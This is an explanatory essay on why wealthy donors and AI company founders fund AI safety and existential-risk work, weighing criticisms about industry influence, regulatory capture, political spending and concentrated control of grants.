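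The 2016 article *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that private money can adapt faster than government funding in a rapidly changing field. It adds that large gifts from well-known people make a subject easier to take seriously, which mattered when talk of dangerous AI still prompted jokes about *The Terminator*.

### Did technology donors see the danger first?

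Some people credit these donors with understanding the technology before the public did. Tallinn and Musk both invested early in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reports that this experience first made them worry that superhuman AI might destroy humanity.

Tallinn himself attributes his concern more to an argument he read on a blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky was then writing. The argument was that an AI system could improve itself repeatedly until nobody could switch it off. Tallinn has described checking such arguments much as he would check a program, by looking for the bug. Kahn reports that the views of another theorist, Nick Bostrom, influenced Musk.

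Moskovitz and Tuna came to AI by comparing causes. They can fairly say that they were early, since *Our Story* notes that they began work on pandemics and AI years before COVID-19 and ChatGPT. Closeness to the technology can't explain their early start, because most AI researchers in 2014 were closer to it and less worried. Technical experience probably helped some donors take seriously the argument for worrying about AI, but that argument came mostly from people who were not building AI.

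Anthropic's founders have a stronger claim to inside knowledge because they build the systems they warn about. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says he worries most about misuse in biology, because an attack could be very destructive and is hard to defend against.

### What donors say moved them

Four motives recur in the donors' interviews and writing. Many donors have more than one, and each would lead to somewhat different giving.

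**Concern about risk** is clearest in Musk and Tallinn. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and, like Tallinn, backed OpenAI when it was meant as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind. In 2018 Tallinn said he was increasing his donations because he thought the human economy quite likely would not survive the arrival of human-level AI, which would make his money worthless. He also gave cryptocurrency to Faculty, a London AI company he had invested in, for research on making present systems fairer and easier to understand. He told Kahn that the same methods might make it safer to use a system smarter than people.

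Vitalik Buterin expressed a similar concern in a note attached to an Ethereum transaction in May 2021. He wrote that he would destroy most of his remaining Shiba Inu coins because he did not want the power that came with them, and that he would give the rest to a charity that worked to prevent large-scale loss of life and took a long-term view.

**Belief in measurable good** brought Moskovitz and Tuna to the field, though they had no particular attachment to it at first. They were influenced early on by learning that adding iodine to salt cheaply prevents a leading cause of intellectual disability. In 2011 Tuna began a list of possible causes, which grew to hundreds, from malaria to the arts. Researchers made a few calls about each one and asked how important, solvable and crowded it was. If a cause passed, they might speak to as many as 50 people before choosing a project. Tuna told Cha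 that catastrophic risks made the list because the couple "wanted to include anything that could seriously derail humanity's progress".

Two of Anthropic's founders had similar interests long before they were rich. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Jared Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei, then doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing how to work out which charitable causes could do the most good. Oddly, the search for measurable good has led donors to a cause whose results nobody can measure. These donors can compare the size of the problems and the money already going to them, but they have to guess how much a grant will reduce the risk.

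Some donors are motivated as much by hope for a transformed human future as by fear of catastrophe. In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected continued progress to bring "an extraordinarily bright future", and in an earlier post it had called global catastrophes the most worrying objection to its optimism about economic development. Amodei combines the same views. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* recounts that he wrote an essay on how AI might cure diseases and end poverty before he wrote the one about its dangers. A donor with these hopes would count it as a great loss if nobody ever built AI, and so has more reason to fund work that makes AI safe than campaigns to stop it.

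**A sense of duty about sudden wealth** could lead a donor to almost any cause. In *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna* (2010), the couple's letter for the Giving Pledge (a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth), Moskovitz described his Facebook fortune as a tool for benefiting the world. Three years later he wrote that the money had "pooled up around us right now, but it belongs to the world".

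Amodei argues that rich people have an obligation to give. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* that he wants to prevent a concentration of wealth that would "break society". He also told an interviewer that he was uneasy about the power AI companies had gained "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth is therefore partly a response to inequality, and it does not commit them to funding work on existential risk. The successes Amodei cites are the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV/AIDS, which have saved lives in poor countries.

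Not every early donor to the field accepts this duty. Fore mentions reports that Peter Thiel urged Musk to abandon the Giving Pledge, arguing that Bill Gates would give the money to "left-wing nonprofits".

### Carnegie, Rockefeller and the internet fortunes

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, sees the new AI money as the "third wave" of American philanthropy, following money from industrialists of the late 1800s and from founders of internet companies. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) quotes Andrew Carnegie's view that "the man who dies thus rich dies disgraced". Carnegie gave away about $350 million, most of his fortune, and put the rest in a trust that still makes grants more than a century later. Amodei has held up Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller as examples because he thinks they felt they owed something to the society that made them rich.

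The historian Benjamin Soskis, of the Urban Institute, sees reason to expect AI donors to act more urgently than earlier ones, because their wealth comes with a sense of both "extreme peril" and "really transformative promise". Pollard writes that the industrialists set up large, permanent institutions to deal with the root causes of social problems, and that the first internet donors brought more data and a greater willingness to take risks. A permanent trust makes little sense to a donor who, like Tallinn, thinks money may soon be worthless.

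But Soskis also thinks that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Some industrialists gave comparatively little too. Cornelius Vanderbilt, who made his fortune in railroads, gave $1 million to found Vanderbilt University but little else.

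## Two criticisms of the money

Critics outside the field mostly object that this money serves the AI industry, whatever the donors intend. Critics inside it tend to share the donors' aims but object that too few people control the money. Answering one criticism does not answer the other, because a hundred small foundations could all promote the industry's interests, and a single billionaire could spend heavily to oppose them.

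### Does the money serve the AI industry?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction makes AI look immensely powerful, which helps companies attract investors. They also say it draws attention away from the harm that AI already does, and builds support for rules that the largest companies can afford to follow more easily than their competitors can.

Timnit Gebru made the first two claims in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She is a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In her account, donors who feared a hostile superhuman machine decided someone should build a friendly one. That was OpenAI's stated purpose in 2015, when Musk, Thiel and others pledged $1 billion. Gebru argues that OpenAI's GPT-3 set off a race to build larger models, which produced hateful text and disinformation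 on a large scale. Anthropic joined the race after raising $704 million, most of it, she writes, from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

The early history of DeepMind also fits her account. According to Campos and Schiff, Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel, who was then the leading donor to Yudkowsky's institute and became DeepMind's first investor. So the small group that funded the first research on AI risk also helped start three of the companies now building advanced AI.

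Defenders of the donors say that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. The argument about raising money elsewhere is plausible for OpenAI, which already had rich backers. It is less convincing for DeepMind, because in 2010 few investors would have considered a start-up that aimed to build human-level AI. Some people in the field share Gebru's worry. Lightcone Infrastructure, one of the field's central organisations, closed a core programme partly because the programme might have been speeding up AI.

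Gebru later developed the argument with Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement and is now among its harshest critics. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of beliefs, including effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to become more than human). In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that these beliefs drive much of the effort to build human-level AI and have roots in eugenics. They also argue that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability while they gather power.

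The philosopher Alice Crary makes a related historical point in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026). Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and when he coined "existential risk" four years later, the potential he wanted to protect included humanity's chance to become posthuman. On this view, warning of doom and promising utopia are both ways to advertise the same product.

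The history is largely right, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real, since an idea with odd origins can still be true. The critics' figures should also be read with care. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres say a group of billionaires has put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL beliefs. Most of that must be business investment, since the known charitable gifts to the field total a few billion at most. The group also includes Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm has backed campaigns against the AI rules that many of the other billionaires' grantees support.

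Some evidence suggests that frightening talk about AI is bad for business. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Amodei replied that the public distrusts AI companies mainly because they have not yet delivered on promises such as curing cancer. Even if warnings do alarm voters, they might still persuade investors that the technology is worth billions.

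### Present harms and the tobacco comparison

Gebru's second claim is that "research priorities follow the funding". Her example is a 2022 AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which advertised $100,000 in prizes for the best papers and named the FTX Future Fund as its sponsor. She had never seen prizes of that size in an academic field. She would rather see support for projects like Te Hiku Media, which builds language technology to revive te reo Māori and licenses its data so that Māori benefit first.

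This claim assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Campos and Schiff report that researchers who study present harms and those who study extinction came to resent each other, partly because they competed for publicity and money. But they also report that the first group has been unusually successful with governments, whose AI strategies very often contain long sections on ethics. The two groups want some of the same things, such as independent audits. The prizes at one workshop are too little evidence to settle whether the money itself changed what researchers study.

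*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, gives a more general account of how such influence could work. It compares large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and argues that funding helps a company appear responsible, influence what universities do, steer the questions that individual scientists ask, and find sympathetic academics whose names it can use. None of this requires a bribe or a faked result, because a company can fund honest scientists whose questions happen to suit it.

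The comparison with tobacco companies only partly fits existential-risk funding. Tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on the dangers of cigarettes, whereas these donors pay for research on how AI could kill everyone. Most of the money also comes from individuals rather than companies. But a company could still benefit if researchers concentrated on the dangers of future models instead of those of its current products, and some of the individual donors have owned shares in AI companies.

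### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also mainly blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his post. He argues that Anthropic could comply with strict rules easily, while start-ups and the makers of open-source models could not.

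In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) answered by citing SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei has since said that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller competitors.

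The exemption protects start-ups but not medium-sized competitors. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year, 130 times the threshold. A competitor with less than a hundredth of that revenue could still have the same duties. This hardly matters under SB 53, because publishing a safety protocol costs little. It would matter more if the law also required testing and outside evaluation, as Anthropic now wants.

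Kahn thinks a rule can favour large firms somewhat and still be worth having. Restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and few people want to abolish the rules.

Sacks and Gebru both say that talk of catastrophe benefits Anthropic, but they want opposite things. Sacks fears a government agency that would make developers wait for approval, while Gebru wants companies to be accountable for the harm their products do now, which would probably require more regulation.

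### Anthropic's political donations

Anthropic gave $20 million to the advocacy group Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) argued that AI's rapid progress had strengthened the case for safeguards. It pointed to its own Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company wants governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules and, as a last resort, block models that could cause a catastrophe.

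Some of the policies in the announcement would also help Anthropic commercially. For example, the company supports action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic presents such action as a matter of national security, but it would also protect the company's main product.

Some members of Congress see the campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

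Accounts differ on what the $40 million pays for. Anthropic states that both gifts are only for public education and policy work, and that the group may not use them to influence any election. Earle calls the group a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. He reports that it gave $3 million to another committee supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator then running for Congress. *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really About* (Houghtaling, 2026) likewise describes super PACs active in that race as backed by Anthropic.

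These accounts are compatible if other donors paid for the election spending. Even then, Anthropic's money could have supported that spending indirectly, because a group that has $40 million for education can save its other donations for campaigns.

People at Anthropic also give to politics directly. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found from federal records that Anthropic's employees had made 302 donations to candidates' campaigns by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. OpenAI's employees had given about $300,000. Anthropic's employees gave the most to Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law, who received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, who led the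 effort to pass SB 53 and received more than $110,000. Anthropic says its employees give as private citizens.

### The reply: much of the industry opposes these rules

Much of the AI industry is fighting the laws that come out of the fear of extinction, which it would have little reason to do if that fear served its interests. Super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm have spent heavily to block state AI rules and to punish the legislators who propose them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). One of them, Leading the Future, spent millions against Bores, who lost despite about $10 million in support from groups linked to Anthropic.

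Some of the field's organisations want far more than SB 53 requires. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development, and some campaigners want a moratorium until developers can guarantee that their next systems will be safe. Marketing would be an unlikely motive for a company to fund such campaigns, because they could block its next product.

This reply weighs against the broad claim that the money serves the industry as a whole. It is weaker against the narrower claim about Anthropic, which could gain from rules that OpenAI opposes. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, describe the election spending as a sign of political divisions within the industry, so what hurts one company may help another. The reply also applies only to grantees who seek legal limits. Much of the field's technical research aims to make models do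 what people want, which also makes them better products.

The money also hasn't always achieved what its donors wanted. Bores's opponents used his support from Public First to call him beholden to billionaires. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October, AI super PACs generally faced hostility from both parties and were changing their tactics.

### Do too few people control the money?

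The best-known criticism from inside the field is *Democratising Risk* (2024), by the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. They argue that the field grew out of a single outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being, and strong longtermism, which often prioritises effects on the distant future.

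Few people hold all three views. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous for a field to rely on one unusual outlook when nobody knows which moral theory is right, though they do not conclude that the approach is false. They also note that millionaires and billionaires provide a disproportionate share of the field's money and often hold advisory positions.

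One of their examples is the belief, held by many leading writers on existential risk, that nobody can stop an important technology for long. These writers therefore recommend building protective technologies before dangerous ones, and rarely study bans. Cremer and Kemp think the belief is too pessimistic. A 1976 treaty prohibited the use of weather modification as a weapon, and it seems to have held back further research. If the main funder shared the pessimism, research on bans would go unfunded, and the field would never find out whether the belief was wrong.

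The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who are not part of the movement, wrote in 2023 that AI safety was a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff attribute this partly to the online subculture from which much of the field grew, which favoured calculation and used its own blog in place of academic journals. By their account, the uniformity is older than the big money. Funders can still preserve such a culture by hiring and funding people who reason in familiar ways.

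Dependence on a few funders can also discourage criticism. Cremer's *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post about writing the original paper, describes how senior scholars tried to stop that paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She called control of a field by a few donors and their advisers "bad epistemics at best and corruption at worst". Her proposed remedies included breaking up the big funding bodies, paying for critical work and giving ordinary members some control over grants.

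Several funders replied under the post. One wrote that whoever had given this warning "didn’t speak for Open Philanthropy", and another offered to pay for thorough criticism of the movement's ideas. These are good answers to the charge of retaliation, and Cremer herself did not know whether the scholars' fears were justified. But people who depend on one funder may stay quiet even if it would never punish them. Other readers thought the paper was weak, and that funders should be free to stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments. That is fair, but where one funder dominates, the same few people decide which arguments are bad.

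### One large grantmaker or two?

By 2026, with a great deal of new money expected from the staff of AI companies, the criticism had become a practical question of whether new donors should double the size of Coefficient Giving or build a second grantmaker of the same size.

The case for a second large funder rests partly on how much grantees depend on Coefficient Giving, which supplies so much of the field's money that many organisations could not replace it as their main funder. One official's doubtful judgement can decide whether such an organisation survives, and staff ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving would think. A scandal or a fall in the funder's wealth would hurt all these organisations at once, as the collapse of FTX hurt its grantees. A single funder also finds it hard to handle both a $100 million grant and a $100,000 one needed within weeks.

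The main argument against having more funders is that it also creates more chances to fund something harmful. When each funder can act alone, a dangerous project needs support from only the most enthusiastic one. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 30% of good projects and wrongly accepts 10% of harmful ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Number of funders | Good projects that every funder rejects | Harmful projects that at least one funder accepts |
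|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 10 | Almost none | 65% |

With these invented numbers, a second funder adds 21 good projects in every 100 and nine harmful ones. A third adds only about six good ones and another eight harmful ones. This supports having two or a few large grantmakers more than having many. But if harmful projects in AI safety do much more damage than good ones do good, even adding a second funder might be a mistake. Funders can lower the risk by sharing their assessments before they pay, though the more they defer to one another, the less their independence helps.

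The benefit also disappears if the second funder makes the same mistakes as the first. Experienced grantmakers are rare, so a new organisation would be tempted to hire them from Coefficient Giving. Grantees would then have a second source of money if the first failed, but a good project that one funder misjudged would probably fare no better with the other. New grantmakers would probably also make worse decisions at first. The idea appeals to people who advise donors or run smaller funds, some of whom would gain from it.

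### The reply: few others would pay

The donors did not push anyone else aside. The AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the community as "very fringe". Another researcher, Naomi Saphra, compares their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone who wants to convert them. Moskovitz and Tuna had no other funders to share control with, and if they had waited for some, many of the field's organisations might never have started. Coefficient Giving has also asked other donors to join it.

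This is a good defence of the donors' past conduct, but it does not show that concentrated funding is harmless. A funder that came to dominate by accident can still make mistakes that affect the whole field. The defence also weakens as the subject becomes popular. Saphra says safety research is now a "super, super hot topic" among students, so other funders may be easier to find than they were ten years ago.

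Campos and Schiff instead suggest seeking many small donors and a broad public following, as the environmental and animal welfare movements did. Such a base would survive the loss of any one billionaire. But it might pull the field towards the risks that most alarm the public, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

### Foundations in a democracy

Rob Reich, whom Berger cited in favour of philanthropy, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large foundations in general fit badly into a democracy because they hold public power without answering to anyone. Companies that perform badly lose customers and governments lose votes, but a foundation can ignore its critics for as long as its money lasts. The public also funds part of the giving through tax relief. In the earlier example, the employee's gift of $100,000 in shares leaves the Treasury up to $53,000 worse off than if she had sold them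 and kept the proceeds, yet she alone chooses the charity.

Reich does not want to abolish foundations. He values their long time horizons and the variety they can add to what governments fund. Work on existential risk suits a long horizon, but its funding adds little variety if most of the money follows one grantmaker's judgement.

Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, applies a similar argument to the AI companies' own giving. "The fox can't guard the henhouse", she says in Gamboa (2026), *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*. She thinks the public should define what AI companies owe to society, and that governments should do their own research on AI. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Gamboa that the company is open about decisions that conflict with its commercial interests and publishes research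 on the bad things AI does. That openness informs the public but doesn't give it the control DeVaan wants it to have.

Cremer and Kemp propose involving the public through surveys and organised deliberation. But future people, whom much of this work is meant to protect, can't take part. A public vote would also probably favour familiar causes, so it might rule out the risky, neglected projects that are the donors' best argument for private money. A citizens' assembly could perhaps set broad priorities and leave individual grants to specialists.

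### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much say the public should have over private gifts. Others depend on facts:

- Do warnings of extinction bring AI companies more in investment than they cost in public hostility and regulation?
- Would researchers and governments have done more about present harms if donors had not funded work on extinction?
- Do the rules that Anthropic supports cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic, relative to their size?
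- How much of the donors' money goes to groups that seek limits the companies oppose, and how much to work that also improves the companies' products?
- Did Anthropic's $40 million free other money at Public First Action for elections?
- When Coefficient Giving rejects a good project, how often does another funder pay for it?
- Do researchers avoid certain questions or conclusions because they fear losing grants?
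- Would a second large grantmaker make different decisions from the first, or hire the same people and repeat its mistakes?

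## What donors' conduct shows about their motives

Most very rich people say that they want to improve the world, so it means little when a particular donor does. In *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) used automated text analysis to study tweets by the 100 richest people in technology, as ranked by Forbes, and statements from the websites of their charitable projects. The group often promised to make the world a better place, but did not differ from other extremely wealthy people in this.

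Donors' conduct reveals more about their motives when their financial interests conflict with their stated aims, because each possible motive then predicts different conduct.

| Motive | Conduct it predicts | Conduct it struggles to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about risk | Giving that continues without applause, support for limits that would cost the donor money | Speeding up AI with no plausible gain in safety |
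| Financial interest | Keeping AI shares, making gifts that raise their value | Giving the shares away, calling for limits on the company |
| Influence over the technology | Asking for board seats, votes or regular access | Gifts with no role for the donor |
| Reputation | Publicity, popular causes, a quick exit when a cause becomes embarrassing | Anonymous gifts, causes that most people find odd |
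| Tax savings | Gifts of assets that have risen in value, timed to suit the donor's tax bill | Gifts that bring no tax relief |

Tax is the easiest motive to assess. Even after the deduction, the employee in the earlier example is $47,000 worse off if she gives her shares away than if she sells them and keeps the money. Tax relief lowers the cost of such a gift, but it mainly explains why donors give assets such as shares or cryptocurrency instead of cash. Kahn reports that Jaan Tallinn, for example, gave the London AI company Faculty 350 units of ether and 50 bitcoins, worth about $750,000 in total at the time. Tallinn told Kahn that if he had sold the coins first, he would have had to pay capital gains tax and would have had less to give.

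Tallinn's investment company also owned just under 9% of Faculty. But even if the $750,000 gift had raised Faculty's value by the full amount, that stake would have gained less than $68,000.

Donors give up much less when they give to a foundation or donor-advised fund that they control in practice, because they still decide where the money goes.

### Tallinn's investments in the companies he fears

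Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. He also led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, while paying for research on how such companies might destroy humanity. Kahn lists him among OpenAI's early backers, but Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that he offered to support OpenAI's safety research but put no money in.

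The simplest explanation for his investment in Anthropic is that he expected to make a profit. He says he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", and has given three more specific reasons. The first is that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors. The second is that he can give away more if he is richer. The third is that he thinks safety research will need his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should be worth most.

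This defence has problems. The investors Tallinn displaced could put their money into another AI company. And if founders can easily raise money elsewhere, they don't have to listen to a worried investor. Tallinn did try to have some influence at Anthropic. He declined a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he trusted to represent his concerns.

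By 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded had declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. He still told Semafor that Anthropic was far more careful than its rivals, but he was not sure anyone should be doing its work.

Investing can also make a company look safer than it is, and make the investor reluctant to criticise it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly for these reasons. Tallinn accepts the criticism is fair and says it gave him pause at the time, but he doubts the world would be better off if he had refused to invest. He also concedes that the insurance might not pay out in time. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so much of the money would have been stuck if dangerous AI had arrived before Anthropic went public.

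Tallinn wants governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train new models, which would probably lower the value of his own investments. This position and his gifts of tens of millions of dollars a year are good evidence that he is concerned about existential risk, but they don't rule out that he also wants to be rich. The most useful figure would be the share of his AI profits that he eventually gives away. Outsiders can't calculate it, partly because he estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list leaves out about half of his giving.

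### The OpenAI grant and its board seat

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the terms of its disputed $30 million grant to OpenAI, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy got no shares. It thought that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that only worked on reducing risk.

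The grantmaker's declared purpose was influence. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for more safety research.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the writer Ben Hoffman (2017) argued that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was a bad bargain. If the sum was small to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most likely the endorsement of a respected safety funder. If it was large, the grant was helping to expand an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous. By his count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

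Hoffman assumed that the grant was small because it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founding donors had pledged. One of his readers objected that pledged money is not the same as money received, and later figures support this point. OpenAI received only about $135 million in donations, so the grant was more than a fifth of the total, if the total includes it. OpenAI therefore had an ordinary reason to want the money, which makes Hoffman's theory about the endorsement less necessary. The grant's larger share also strengthens his other objection, that the money helped OpenAI grow.

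A defender who was involved in the grant has since reviewed it with Karnofsky. The defender says OpenAI would have managed without the $30 million, most likely by setting up its for-profit company and seeking investors before 2019, when it did so. The original donors might also have given more, on this account. The defender adds that start-ups commonly offer board seats to major early funders, and hopes that Open Philanthropy's involvement slowed OpenAI down.

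Critics reply that with less money OpenAI might have made slower progress or accepted worse terms, even if it would have survived. AI research is unpredictable, and a laboratory with more money can try more experiments before it has to impress investors. The worry seems reasonable, because the original donors never paid most of what they had pledged and so were not a reliable alternative. Investors might have been, but they would have judged a younger company with fewer results. Turning to them earlier could also have made OpenAI more commercial sooner, which few of the critics would have welcomed.

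It is also unclear what the seat achieved. Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did. According to a second-hand account, one of its staff believes the partnership did lead to good changes but can't describe them because of a confidentiality agreement.

Open Philanthropy got no shares, so profit is a poor explanation for the grant, but friendship is harder to exclude. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were advising Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the grant. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, report that Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policies. Favouring friends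 and trusting people one knows well may lead a funder to make the same grant.

### Moskovitz and Tuna give up their Anthropic shares

Dustin Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, their spokesman told the New York Times (quoted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). The stake would be worth billions of dollars today.

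Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion when the couple made the transfer. Pollard reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 25 times as much, when the company went public in November 2026. The value of each share rose by a smaller multiple because Anthropic had issued many new ones, but the couple still gave up the right to a very large gain. On the day the shares began trading, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

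An investor who mainly wanted profit would have kept the shares and would not have called for the company to slow down. This case is the clearest evidence here against a financial motive. The sacrifice was easier because the couple already had a fortune from Facebook, but few billionaires in the same position have done anything similar.

The transfer is weaker evidence about influence, because the spokesman would not name the nonprofit. If the couple control it, they can still decide when it sells the shares and who gets the money. Their tax relief also depends on what kind of nonprofit it is, since donors can deduct much less for untraded shares given to a typical private foundation. Whoever runs the nonprofit has a reason to want a high share price, because it will then have more to give away.

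Concern for reputation explains Moskovitz's statement in 2026 better than it explains the couple's earlier transfer of their Anthropic shares. They moved the shares well over a year before the company went public, when it was still on good terms with most of the field. By the time it went public, a large personal profit would have been awkward for the main funder of AI safety groups. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes prominent safety researchers breaking with the company in the months before the share sale. One of them, Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on its first day of trading.

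### Musk starts his own AI company

Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. In 2023 he both signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development and founded an AI company, xAI.

Musk could have been sincere both times. A person who expects others to build dangerous AI may decide to build it more carefully, which is roughly how Anthropic's founders explain their company. But his conduct would also fit a wish for control. OpenAI says that in 2017 he asked for a majority of the shares in a planned for-profit company, initial control of its board and the job of chief executive. This account needs some caution because OpenAI published it in 2024, while Musk was suing the organization, and had an obvious interest in presenting him this way.

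Musk's recent charitable giving has little to do with AI safety. *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week* (Tronco, 2026) reports that the Musk Foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025. More than $310 million went to another nonprofit Musk founded, which runs a school near Austin, Texas. Another $20 million went to a donor-advised fund whose grants Musk advises on. Two organisations in Memphis, where xAI has its largest data centres, received $15.3 million between them for health care and work on poverty. That leaves at most $55 million for everything else, and none of the gifts Tronco describes went to a catastrophic-risk organisation. The foundation's website, which is 33 words long, does list AI safety among its causes, according to Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), a translation of an article from The Economist.

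The foundation gave away about 2.5% of its $16 billion in assets that year, half the usual 5% minimum, though foundations can make up a shortfall the following year. This is the pattern to expect from a donor who values tax relief and control. Musk can deduct shares when he gives them to the foundation, and much of the money it pays out goes to organisations or accounts that he founded or advises. He may also think a new school is a good use of the money.

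The Memphis gifts could be an attempt to win goodwill near the data centres. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) interprets AI companies' giving in general as "reputation management" by businesses that expect people to resent them for lost jobs and the resources data centres use. Pillai's examples include Musk's promise, soon after Anthropic announced a public benefit fund, to give every child in the United States a share in SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The timing is suggestive, but Pillai has no evidence from inside the companies.

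Musk's small donations to AI safety show that such research is now a low priority in his giving, but they do not prove that he has stopped worrying about AI. Internazionale reports that he regards his businesses as his main contribution to humanity and has a low opinion of philanthropy. If he believes that xAI makes the world safer, he would see little reason to fund safety research elsewhere.

### Thiel turns against the field

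Peter Thiel has moved further from his old position than Musk has. He was once the leading donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. In lectures in 2025, he argued that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop science to protect people from catastrophe, and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

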